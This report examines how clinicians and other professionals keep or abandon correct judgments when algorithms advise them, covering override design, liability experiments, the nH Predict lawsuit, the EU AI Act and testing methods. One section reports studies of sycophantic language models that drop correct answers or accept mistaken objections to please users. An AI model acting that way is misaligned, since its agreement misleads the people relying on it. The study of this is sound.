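The complementary algorithm is wrong about every type-E engineer, but it led to better decisions than the most accurate algorithm because participants mostly overrode it for engineers and benefited from it elsewhere. They went against 26% of its recommendations, compared with 20% of the most accurate algorithm's. If people followed every recommendation, the complementary algorithm couldn't beat the most accurate one.

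This design deliberately contradicts some correct judgments, so it depends on people keeping them. It could do harm in a hospital where doctors tend to defer to the system. Giving no advice is safer because there is no wrong advice to follow, but people also lose any help they would have received in those cases.

The game made the design unusually easy to use, because participants could see the whole pool of applicants and the rule behind the advice. Even so, 376 of the 961 who received advice answered a question about their algorithm incorrectly, and among those 376 the differences between the algorithms were largely insignificant. A real developer would also need records of which cases people get wrong without advice. McLaughlin and Spiess show how to build recommendations from such records, assuming that people are more willing to take advice on the cases they would otherwise get wrong.

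### Sending disagreements to a second expert

If the first doctor and the machine disagree, a second doctor can settle the case. In the earlier System A example, the doctors and the machine disagreed on 170 cases. The doctors kept 48 of their 60 correct answers and accepted 80 of the machine's 110 corrections.

A second doctor will probably struggle with the same cases as the first. Suppose this doctor sides with the correct colleague in 52 of the 60 cases and with the correct machine in 75 of the 110. The retention rate rises from 80% to 87%, but the uptake rate falls from 73% to 68%. The hospital gets one fewer correct decision and has paid for 170 extra readings. A second doctor with more experience or better information, such as findings from a new examination of the patient, would do better.

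The first doctor also has to answer before seeing the advice. If she sees it first and quietly gives in, there is no disagreement to send to a second doctor. The system shouldn't rely on her to ask for help, because in *Who Goes First?*, radiologists who decided before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

The closest real evidence comes from the English breast screening data described earlier, in which two readers with arbitration did better than the first reader alone. However, those disagreements were between two humans.

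Using a second machine to settle disagreements between the expert and the first machine is cheaper but riskier. Gor and colleagues report that when one of the two advisers in the quiz tournament repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other adviser's correct answer 64.5% of the time.

### The override control

The control for rejecting advice can undo all these protections, and one issue is who may use it. Hart's objection changed the treatment after a physician happened to overhear it. A hospital could let any nurse pause the protocol an alert triggers until a physician has seen the patient. The pause would need a short time limit, because delay is dangerous when the alert is right.

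Another issue is how much more work it takes to override the advice than to accept it. Allegheny's call workers, for example, needed a supervisor's approval to reject a mandatory label. Extra steps like this discourage careless overrides, as Meehl would have wanted, but they also discourage correct overrides by people who are unsure.

Small delays add up when rejecting an alert takes longer than accepting it. Suppose a nurse gets 50 alerts in a shift, 45 of them irrelevant, and rejecting one takes 30 seconds while accepting one takes two seconds. Rejecting the 45 would take more than 22 minutes, and accepting them would take a minute and a half. If accepting most of the irrelevant alerts is harmless, she has a good reason to accept them unread, and she may then accept a dangerous one unread too.

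Asking for a reason makes overriding the system take more effort, and it is worthwhile only if someone reads the reasons and compares them with what happened to the patients. If several nurses reject sepsis alerts in the same month because the patient is on dialysis, the hospital can add dialysis to the system's inputs.

Many systems could ask for a brief explanation whenever a person's first answer differs from the advice, whether the person then keeps that answer or accepts the advice. Accepting the advice would then take as much effort as rejecting it, and the hospital would have a record of the correct judgments people abandoned as well as those they kept.

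A cruder control lets people switch the adviser off. In another part of the quiz tournament, the AIs could answer on a team's behalf unless the team muted them. One team did so after an AI answered "Willy Wonka", with 90% confidence, when the correct answer was Christ. Gor and colleagues estimate that muting helped eight of the nine teams, and that these eight captured 79% of the points they could have gained with perfect foresight. However, 73% of the muting decisions came too late, often after the AI had lost the team points. One strong team muted its AIs too readily and missed out on their help.

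### Assistants that respond to objections

A chatbot can change its advice when someone objects to it. This removes the pressure to abandon a correct judgment, but it also withdraws a needed correction when the person is wrong. Language models tend to agree with users too readily, which is known as sycophancy. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) attributes this tendency to training that rewards positive feedback from users.

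If an assistant accepts almost every objection, its agreement provides little information. Suppose a doctor thinks her objection has a 50% chance of being right. If the assistant accepts 90% of correct objections and 80% of mistaken ones, its agreement should raise her confidence only to 53%. If it accepted just 10% of mistaken objections instead, its agreement should raise her confidence to 90%.

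Dunlap, Parent and Widenhorn (2026), in *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals*, measured both kinds of yielding in 17 combinations of OpenAI models and settings. They put an invented earlier answer into the conversation, followed by a user's objection with a different answer. One problem, which asked how fast a basketball is moving after rolling down a ramp, had three possible answers, and the researchers used every pairing of them equally often. A model that always gave way would therefore end up right a third of the time, as would one that never did.

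GPT-4.1-nano was right 35% of the time, no better than either of those habits. GPT-4.1 was right 47% of the time. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting accepted every correct objection and rejected every mistaken one. But it also solved the problem every time without help, so this doesn't show how it handles a correct objection when it doesn't know the answer. GPT-4.1 is more informative about that case, because it chose the right answer only 5% of the time when asked directly. Seeing the right answer in the conversation seems to have helped it. These models are now out of date, and the study used only two problems and one form of objection.

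The content of an objection also matters. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that models dropped correct answers when a challenge offered no alternative, and that neither such challenges nor asking again corrected wrong answers. A doctor who only asks "Are you sure?" may therefore lose good advice without fixing bad advice. She will probably do better if she gives her own answer and the fact that supports it, such as the dialysis catheter.

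The system could also evaluate the doctor's objection outside the conversation. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models endorsed a conflicting answer more often when a user raised it as a follow-up than when the models judged both answers side by side. Software could therefore send the doctor's answer and its own to a fresh session without labeling whose is whose. None of these three studies measured what people finally decided, so the effect on the retention rate is unknown.

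### The designs compared

Few of the experiments measured both rates directly, so many of the entries below are inferred from people's accuracy when the machine was right and when it was wrong.

| Design | Effect on retention rate | Effect on uptake rate | Time cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own decision before advice | Probably raises it | Can leave it very low | None measurable among radiologists | Moderate for reduced influence of advice, weak for better decisions |
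| Forced reflection | Raises it | Probably lowers it slightly | Up to 30 seconds per case in the version with a wait | Moderate, from lay people on one task |
| Explanations | Raises or lowers it, depending on the task | Often raises it | Reading time | Good that effects vary, weak on when they help |
| Two candidate answers | No clear effect | Raises it | Reading time | Weak, with no one-candidate comparison |
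| Advice only where it is likely to help | Not measured, though silence removes wrong advice | Not measured | Little for the user, but developers need data on human errors | Good for accuracy in one simple game |
| Second expert for disagreements | Probably raises it | May lower it | One extra judgment per disagreement | Indirect |
| Easier overrides | Probably raises it | May lower it | Saves time | Weak |
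| Assistant that weighs objections | Unknown | Unknown | A short exchange | Tests of models only |

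## What pushes professionals to follow advice they think is wrong?

A well-designed system can help a doctor see that its advice is wrong, but she may still follow it because a rule, a manager or the fear of a lawsuit discourages her from disagreeing. Her decision then counts as an abandoned correct judgment (100), just as it would if the advice had persuaded her. Researchers can't separate these cases using a retention rate unless they also ask people what they believe after they have decided. The distinction matters because an explanation or a recorded first answer may help someone who is losing confidence in a correct judgment, but does little for a nurse who already knows that the order in front of her is wrong.

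Two of the experiments described earlier suggest this kind of compliance. Breast-imaging residents who had chosen the right category sometimes changed the patient's care to match a wrong risk estimate, and two junior doctors in the mock ward stopped a dangerous dose but accepted it when the nurse challenged them. Neither experiment put anyone's job or licence at risk, so they don't show how strong the pressure is in real work.

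### Workplace rules

The sepsis flag in Hart's case was only an alert, but according to Scientific American, the hospital's protocol made it an instruction, and Hart's clinical objection came across as defiance. The hospital told the magazine that AI supports its staff's judgment and does not replace it. A hospital can sincerely hold that policy and still have routines that leave nurses little room to use their judgment.

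Some rules allow professionals to disagree with a system but make disagreeing slow. Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, estimates that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert, which takes them away from patients they already know are at high risk. Kaiser says decisions remain with the care teams.

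The broadest evidence on such rules comes from a survey by National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the United States. It surveyed its members between January and March 2024 and received more than 2,300 responses. Among nurses whose facilities use a scoring system to predict a patient's outcome, risk of complications or readiness for discharge, 40% said they could not change the scores to reflect their own judgment. Among those whose facilities use devices that capture images and sound to assess things like pain and wounds, 29% said they could not change the software's assessments.

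The union was campaigning for a pause on AI in health care, and nurses with complaints may have been more likely to respond. Its press release gives no response rate, so the percentages may not hold for nurses in general. Also, nurses who can't edit a score may not have to follow it. A hospital might reasonably leave the machine's score unchanged to keep a record of what the machine advised, and let nurses enter their own assessments beside it.

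A locked score does more damage when a decision follows from it automatically. Half the respondents said their employer uses software to estimate how ill each patient is and how many hours of nursing care the patient will need. Of these nurses, 69% said their own assessments did not match the software's. The survey can't show who was right. But if the hospital sets staffing by the software's figure, a nurse who correctly thinks the figure is too low can't override it at the bedside, because staffing was decided elsewhere.

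### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Employers can also leave staff formally free to disagree with a system but judge them by how closely they follow its advice. A lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth may show whether this happened at a large company. It concerns nH Predict, a program from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth that projects how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Former patients who had private Medicare plans from UnitedHealth, or their heirs, allege that the company used nH Predict to deny care, although its policy documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

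According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the news organisation STAT reported that internal documents showed managers setting a goal for clinical employees to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. If the goal applied to each patient, a stay projected at 20 days could vary by less than five hours. If it applied to an employee's average, the employee could keep one patient longer but would have to discharge others sooner to compensate. Either way, the goal would discourage correct overrides as much as careless ones.

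UnitedHealth disputes the premise. A spokesperson for Optum, its health services division, told Becker's that the tool is a guide to what care a patient may need and that coverage decisions are based on Medicare's criteria and the plan's terms. The spokesperson also said the lawsuit has no merit (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

No court has yet decided who is right. Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the claims because federal law overrides them, but let two contract claims go ahead. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) postpones the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions until later in the case. The order cites a Senate investigation's finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth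 and nH Predict in 2019. That increase doesn't establish that the software caused the denials, or that they were wrong.

The same order requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions, and on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who make recommendations about this care. Those records could show what happened to employees who disagreed with a projection, but the court does not expect the case to be ready for trial until around 6 December 2027, according to its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify a class action. In August 2026 the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence, according to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026).

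### How jurors judge a doctor who disagrees

Doctors usually have more freedom than nurses or insurance staff to reject a machine's advice, but they may have to defend the decision in court. Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and his colleagues tested how jurors would judge such decisions in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. More than 1,300 members of the public read about two radiologists whose patients were suing them, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed lung cancer. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned how often the AI was wrong.

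Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, give these results for the brain bleed:

| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI involved | just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned how often its all-clears are wrong | about 33% |
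| AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |

The radiologist made the same error in every condition, but participants were about 17 percentage points more likely to blame the radiologist for missing the bleed when the AI had flagged it than when there was no AI. In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer, more than when the AI had also missed it.

Telling participants about error rates made them more lenient. The fall from 50% to about 33% comes from the scenario in which the AI also missed the bleed, so it doesn't measure how much disclosure helps a radiologist who contradicted the AI. Bettelheim reports more generally that fewer participants ruled against the doctor once they had error data, and Bernstein says that people who know AI makes mistakes have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it.

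An invented example shows why the error rate is relevant to the defence. Suppose 20 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI flags 18 of them along with 5% of the other 980. Of its 67 flags, 49 are false. A radiologist who dismisses one of these flags will usually be right, but a juror who hears only about the patient with a bleed has no way to know that.

A second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in 2026 and as a preprint titled *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, varied how the radiologist used the AI. The 282 participants read about a patient with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI flagged a brain bleed, but the radiologist reported none. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which is dangerous during a bleed, and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, with the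 AI's result already available. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it.

Participants sided with the patient in 106 of 142 cases (about 75%) after the single reading and in 74 of 140 (53%) after the double reading. Deciding before seeing the advice may therefore protect a radiologist legally as well as protect a correct judgment. The radiologist in the double reading had both formed an independent opinion and looked at the scan twice, so it's not clear which of these influenced the participants.

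Reading about a case is very different from sitting through a trial with lawyers, expert witnesses and other jurors, and AJMC (2026), a journal on managed care, notes that the second study can't predict real outcomes. There are also few legal precedents to compare the results with. But the pressure on doctors depends as much on what they expect a jury to do as on what it would do. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast-imaging specialists in which more than 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. The article also reports that some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently on the stored images, so a radiologist who dismisses a mark knows that a patient's lawyer could later find it.

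### Deciding before anyone knows

In both experiments, every radiologist had missed a real abnormality, so whenever the AI disagreed, it was right. Those disagreements are harmful overrides (010). Corrective overrides (101) rarely reach a jury, because a patient whose doctor rightly ignored a false alarm has no injury to sue over. Courts therefore see a skewed sample of overrides, which makes contradicting the AI look worse than it is.

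Hindsight adds to this pressure. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who wrote that lay jurors who can see an abnormality once it is pointed out are hard to persuade to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it. If an AI marked the abnormality, the jury also learns that the radiologist had the mark on the screen.

A radiologist who sees no bleed on a scan where the AI has marked one can't yet know which of them is right. If the AI has probability q of being right, reporting the scan as clear harms the patient with probability q. Accepting the flag harms the patient with probability 1 − q, because someone having a stroke without a bleed may then miss a drug that could have limited the damage. If the two errors are equally harmful, her patients do best when she overrides the AI whenever q is below 50%.

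Her own legal risk gives a different threshold. Suppose that every harmed patient sues, and that she loses 75% of the cases in which she dismissed a correct flag, as in the single-reading version. Neither experiment measured how jurors treat a radiologist who accepted a false flag, so assume that she loses 30% of those. Her chance of losing a lawsuit is then:

if she overrides: 0.75 × q

if she accepts: 0.30 × (1 − q)

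Overriding and accepting the flag are equally risky for her when q is about 29%. Below that, overriding is safer for both her and the patient. Between 29% and 50%, the patient is better off if she overrides, but she is safer if she accepts the flag, even though she is more likely to be right than the machine. If she had read the scan twice, the 75% would fall to 53% and the threshold would rise to about 36%. Her interests would then conflict with the patient's over a narrower range, from about 36% to 50%.

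The 30% is a guess, and the conflict disappears if jurors blame both errors equally. An earlier experiment suggests that accepting advice gives some protection from blame. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) asked roughly 2,000 people to judge doctors whose treatment had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged a doctor who accepted its advice more favourably than one who rejected it. When the AI had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice gave the doctor no similar advantage.

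Accepting advice is not a complete defence, however. The American Council on Science and Health summarises a review of 51 legal cases involving software and a human decision-maker. According to the review, patients may sue doctors who followed a wrong recommendation, on the grounds that the doctors should have checked or disregarded it. A doctor can therefore face a claim for following or rejecting the advice, and cannot know at the time which choice a court would later criticise.

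A doctor who feels pressure to accept a flag they doubt can order another test. That can be good practice when the doctor is really unsure, but Bernstein worries that it will become routine and that the follow-up scans will raise costs and make patients anxious. A study that recorded only final diagnoses could miss this effect, since a doctor can correctly reject a false flag and still order an unnecessary scan because of it.

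### The American Medical Association's proposal

In a survey that the American Medical Association published in March 2026, 81% of physicians said they used AI in their work, and clear liability rules ranked highest among the regulatory steps that would increase their trust in it. The association's House of Delegates adopted a policy on the issue on 9 November 2026, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. Under the policy, the association will campaign for laws that shield doctors from malpractice claims for rejecting an AI tool's advice or not using the tool. The association's position is also that the vendor, manufacturer or distributor should be liable instead of the physician when a defective AI product harms a patient.

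Bettelheim adds that the association wants laws requiring AI companies to carry enough liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. The mock-jury results give some support to disclosure, since a jury can't learn an error rate that the developer keeps private. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that an earlier framework from the association also targets clauses that pass vendors' legal costs on to customers.

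The first part of the policy would remove much of the legal pressure described above. But nobody can identify a corrective override when it happens, so a law that protects doctors who reject advice has to cover harmful overrides too. If the protection were absolute, a doctor who dismissed a correct warning without looking at the scan would be as well protected as one who had examined it carefully. In many of the earlier studies, harmful overrides outnumbered corrective ones, so this could harm patients more than it helped them. A narrower law could protect only doctors who reviewed the case and recorded a reason at the time. This would reward conduct that the participants in the double-reading experiment seemed to respect.

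The second part leaves a gap, because a product can be wrong without being defective. If a system performs as its developer promised and is right on 95% of scans, a doctor who follows it on one of the other 5% may still be the only one held responsible for the error. The association also represents the doctors its policy would protect, but there is evidence for its claim that they bear too much of the blame. Johns Hopkins researchers quoted by Bettelheim found that people consistently held physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers attribute this to the belief that the human operator controls the technology.

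### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of high-risk systems, which include tools for emergency triage, some software that assists judges, and many medical devices that contain AI. Suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly and stop them. The design must also let overseers remain aware that they may tend to rely on the system too much, which the Act calls automation bias, and let them disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

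The word "authority" matters most for someone like Hart. If a hospital's protocol requires a nurse to act on an alert she believes is wrong, it is hard to see how she has the authority to oversee the system that issued it. However, the Act gives these duties to suppliers and employers, and Article 14 does not address whether a court may blame a doctor for an override that turns out badly.

The Act requires that people be able to stay aware of automation bias, but it sets no limit on how often they may follow wrong advice. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise this focus on awareness and argue that the Act does too little to address design and working conditions as causes of the bias. The trial by Qazi and colleagues also gives reason to doubt that awareness is enough, since its physicians had taken a course on evaluating a language model's output and still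 scored much lower when that output was wrong.

The Digital Omnibus amendments have postponed these requirements. The start date has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as triage tools and tools for judges, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

### What American rules require

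The United States has no general equivalent of Article 14. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) influences decision support mainly by deciding which programs count as medical devices and so need its oversight. Its guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, explains four conditions a program must meet to avoid being classed as a device. The most relevant is that health professionals must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. Programs that analyse medical images don't qualify, so the radiology tools in the mock-jury studies remain devices.

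The FDA had previously expected exempt software to offer a range of options, partly because a single answer may encourage automation bias. In its 2026 revision, the agency says it does not intend to enforce device requirements when a program gives a single recommendation because only one option is clinically appropriate, as long as the program meets the other conditions. This puts more weight on the clinician's review of the basis for the recommendation. But a nurse may review the reasons for an alert, find them mistaken, and still have to follow the protocol. The FDA's conditions don't cover how a hospital treats staff who disagree with the software.

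State law comes closer to protecting a clinician's decision to override the system, most clearly in California. *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care*, by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that the state enacted a law in 2026 requiring health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgment when they use clinical AI tools. That could help a nurse whose employer orders her to follow an alert. But a duty on health facilities does not give doctors the immunity from malpractice claims that the American Medical Association wants.

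KFF names no other state with a law of this kind, although legislatures in 30 states passed 115 measures on AI in 2026. Eight states did restrict health insurers from relying solely on AI or automated systems to deny or reduce coverage. Those laws protect patients from fully automated decisions, but they may do little when a manager expects the person deciding to match the algorithm, as STAT alleges happened with nH Predict.

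### Green's objection

Rules like these assume that people can provide the oversight the law requires. Ben Green disputed that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policies. Some banned fully automated decisions, some required that officials be free to depart from the algorithm's advice, and some required meaningful human involvement. Green argued that the evidence shows people are generally unable to provide this oversight, because they defer to bad advice and often make decisions worse when they override the algorithm.

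Green thought that rules requiring human oversight of algorithms can do harm. A government agency can introduce a poor algorithm and point to the official who reviews its output as a safeguard. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on that official instead of the agency or the vendor. Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all, and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public should be able to review that justification before the agency goes ahead.

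Much of the evidence in the earlier sections, including the evidence on bail judges, supports Green's first point. The child-protection workers in Allegheny County and Colorado did better, and they had information that the tool lacked. The objection is therefore strongest where a reviewer has only the information available to the tool.

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price also reply that catching errors is only one reason to involve a human. Others include giving reasons for a decision, treating the affected person with dignity, and keeping a service running when the machine fails. They agree that lawmakers often add a human without thinking about what that person can do. They propose stating the human's role and regulating the human and the machine as one system. This weakens Green's case against human involvement in general, but his objection still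 applies to a rule that relies on the human to catch mistakes.

In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, Laux (2023) accepts more of Green's argument, agreeing that overseers may lack competence and adding that they may have harmful incentives. He would keep them but design institutions on the assumption that they will sometimes fail, and have outsiders scrutinise their work.

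Explaining the problem by ability alone leaves out incentives. Hart had recognised the danger, and some of the staff who worked with nH Predict may have too, if the allegations are true. Better training or a more capable reviewer would not have helped in either case. To meet Green's standard, a hospital would have to show both that its nurses notice when a sepsis alert is wrong and that they can then stop the fluids.

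## How should human and machine be tested together?

A hospital can find out whether nurses notice wrong alerts only by watching them work with wrong alerts. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, systems engineers at Ohio State University, did this in an experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. The university's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) calls it one of the largest of its kind. In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated how concerned they were about each patient.

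All the displays showed the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, the software added nothing, a predicted chance that the patient would soon need emergency care, annotations that highlighted relevant data, or both the prediction and the annotations. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers' own account of the study, reports that nurses did 53% to 67% better than they did unaided when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

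A fall can exceed 100% because these percentages compare the change in nurses' concern with how well the nurses could tell emergencies from other cases without AI, rather than counting errors. Suppose unaided nurses rate their concern at an average of 7 for emergency patients and 4 for other patients. This 3-point gap is 100%. If a misleading prediction lowers their concern about an emergency patient from 7 to 3.4, the drop of 3.6 points is 120% of the gap, and the nurses are less worried about this patient than they normally are about someone who is not in danger.

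An average would hide this. Suppose every prediction is either very accurate, which improves nurses' judgment by 60%, or very misleading, which worsens it by 110%. If one in ten is misleading, their judgment still improves by 43% on average (0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 110). The average stays positive until about 35% of predictions are misleading.

The algorithm did poorly on some cases that unaided nurses found easy, so in principle the nurses could have corrected it. But when they saw the misleading prediction, they tended to misjudge those patients too. Annotations made little difference, even when the data they highlighted didn't support the prediction. Rayo said in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed whatever effect the annotations had.

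Most of the participants were undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses are too few to show how experienced staff would perform. With only ten cases, the most extreme results may depend on very few patients. The percentages compare average concern with and without AI, so they are not a retention rate.

### Joint Activity Testing

The experiment used Joint Activity Testing, a method the Ohio State group has been developing since 2020. Testers choose measures of performance and challenge, then observe people and machine working together as the challenge increases. They plot the results to see whether performance declines gradually or collapses. In the nursing study, the predictions ranged from accurate to misleading.

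Suppose one team scores 90 with accurate predictions, 85 with mediocre ones and 80 with misleading ones, while another scores 99, 96 and 60. Both average 85, but the second team is much more dangerous when the machine fails.

Morey and Rayo say in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* that the method is meant to help testers anticipate how a team will respond to untested situations. That works only if performance changes in a fairly regular way as the challenge increases. The cases that were easy for nurses and hard for the algorithm show how difficult it can be to rank situations by challenge.

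The researchers acknowledge in AI Frontiers that the method is slow, expensive and dependent on expertise. They also warn developers against simply patching each failure a test reveals, because every test misses some failures and a patch can introduce new ones. They would rather use the results to help people recognise and recover from errors that nobody anticipated.

### What to record

To identify the reliance pattern in each case, testers need to record the person's first judgment, the machine's advice, the final decision and the truth. According to *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), recording the first judgment also lets researchers compare the final decisions with the best result possible from combining the human's prediction with the machine's.

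Few studies have measured reliance this closely. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* started with 729 search results and found only 22 studies that objectively measured whether people relied on AI appropriately, and 20 of those used novices.

Asking for a first judgment can change how people respond to advice. If staff will normally see the advice from the start, a test should therefore assign people at random to three groups: one works alone, one sees the advice immediately, and one makes a first judgment before seeing it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) points out that the software can run silently for the group working alone, so the testers still know what it would have advised. Comparing the first two groups on cases the machine gets wrong gives an upper limit on the retention rate, as in the mammogram experiment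 by Chen's team.

The test report should give the counts for all eight patterns, with separate results for cases where the machine was right and cases where it was wrong. A single accuracy figure is too insensitive, because if the human is right and the machine wrong in 3% of cases, a fall in the retention rate from 90% to 70% lowers overall accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points.

Testers also have to decide what counts as a correct answer. Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, note that a model trained to recognise thyroid cancer may find cancers that would never have harmed the patient. If testers judge answers by the laboratory result alone, they will mark a doctor wrong for sensibly advising against a biopsy in such a case. Li and Wang recommend comparing the existing process of care with the same process plus AI, including the decisions that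 follow the diagnosis.

The test should weight errors by the harm they cause, using weights that clinicians agree on before seeing any results. Suppose nurses using one display abandon 12 correct judgments, and each leads to an unnecessary blood test with a weight of 1. With another display they abandon only four, but three lead to an unnecessary blood test and one to a missed case of sepsis with a weight of 20. If both groups started with the same number of correct judgments, the second display has the higher retention rate, but its total harm is 23 instead of 12. Because one rare event can decide such a comparison, the study report should also list severe errors individually.

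### How many cases does a test need?

If a machine is 95% accurate and the human is right on 60% of its errors, only 3% of cases can count towards the retention rate. To estimate a rate r to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a test needs about this many of them:

1.96² × r × (1 − r) / 0.10²

The result is largest when r is 50%, which gives 96 cases. Finding 96 such cases at 3% takes about 3,200 in all. The better the machine, the larger the test has to be:

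| Machine's accuracy | Human right and machine wrong | Total cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12% | 800 |
| 90% | 6% | 1,600 |
| 95% | 3% | 3,200 |
| 99% | 0.6% | 16,000 |

The test has to be even larger if human and machine tend to make the same errors. If the human is right on only 30% of the machine's errors, every total in the table doubles.

These totals assume that each decision is independent, but one person's decisions tend to resemble each other, since some readers give in easily and others hardly ever do. The usual correction multiplies the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of relevant cases per reader and ρ is the correlation between one reader's decisions. Suppose ρ is 0.1 and the machine is 95% accurate. If each reader judges 100 cases, about three are relevant, and the test needs 39 readers and about 3,900 readings. If each judges 400, about 12 are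 relevant, and the test needs 17 readers and about 6,800 readings. With only eight readers, the margin of error would not fall below about 11 points however many cases they judged.

The testers also need many different machine errors, since 96 readings of the same four scans reveal little about other scans. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* lists small samples and failure to account for several patients sharing a clinician among the common weaknesses of studies of systems in use.

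*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that nobody can infer reliance from a case in which the person's first judgment and the advice agree. For yes-or-no questions, expert reviewers can therefore calculate both rates by determining the correct answer only where the two disagree. If the human is right on 85% of the cases the machine gets right, the reviewers would need to check 552 of the 3,200 cases. They would also need to check a sample of the agreements to find errors that human and machine share.

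### Planting errors

Testers can also make machine errors more common in the test by inserting wrong advice or choosing old cases that the system got wrong. The 96 relevant cases require 160 machine errors, since the human is right in 60% of the cases where the machine is wrong. If 30% of the advice is wrong instead of 5%, about 530 readings are enough.

Real errors from the system's records are better than invented ones because they fall on the kinds of cases the system gets wrong. A test that plants errors at random could greatly overestimate the retention rate if the system's real errors are mostly on cases that people also find hard.

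Frequent errors can also change how people respond to advice. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) models how an experiment's design affects a judge's willingness to follow advice. In one of its models, the judge learns when the advice was wrong and becomes less willing to follow it as errors accumulate. If people behave this way, a test with many planted errors would make the retention rate look too high and the uptake rate too low. Withholding the correct answers until the end would reduce this effect, although people can still recognise obvious errors.

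Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, tested the effect of error frequency. In one experiment, 208 online participants looked for a letter T among similar shapes, with help from a simulated algorithm that drew a box around any T it detected. The algorithm was right on 50% to 95% of the images, depending on the group. Sometimes the box surrounded the wrong shape, which participants could see by looking inside it. They almost always caught this error when the algorithm was often wrong, but significantly less often when it was 95% accurate.

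That result is weaker than it looks because each participant in the 95% group saw only two errors of this kind, and Matzen and colleagues' later experiments gave mixed results. In one, the algorithm's accuracy did not significantly affect how often participants caught its errors. In another, participants caught fewer wrongly placed boxes with a 70% accurate algorithm than with more accurate ones.

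Participants told to look out for the algorithm's errors also caught more of them than participants told only to classify every image correctly. If a hospital warns people about errors during a test but not on the ward, the test may therefore overestimate how many errors they will catch on the ward.

To keep errors realistically rare, a tester could show each of 160 readers 19 cases with correct advice followed by one with wrong advice. That again takes 3,200 readings, but far fewer different cases, because every reader can see the same 19 cases with correct advice.

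### Behaviour that changes with use

Even a well-designed test can mislead if it lasts only an afternoon, because people may trust a system more, or ignore it more, after months of use. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes.

Many trials randomly show the advice on some of each doctor's cases and hide it on the rest. Suppose that seeing advice on every case would eventually make doctors follow it 20 percentage points more often, while seeing it on half their cases adds only 10 points. A trial that shows advice on half the cases would miss the other 10 points. If the system is right 95% of the time and the increase is the same for good and bad advice, the trial underestimates doctors' eventual accuracy by 9 points, but overestimates by 10 points how often they will be right when the system is wrong.

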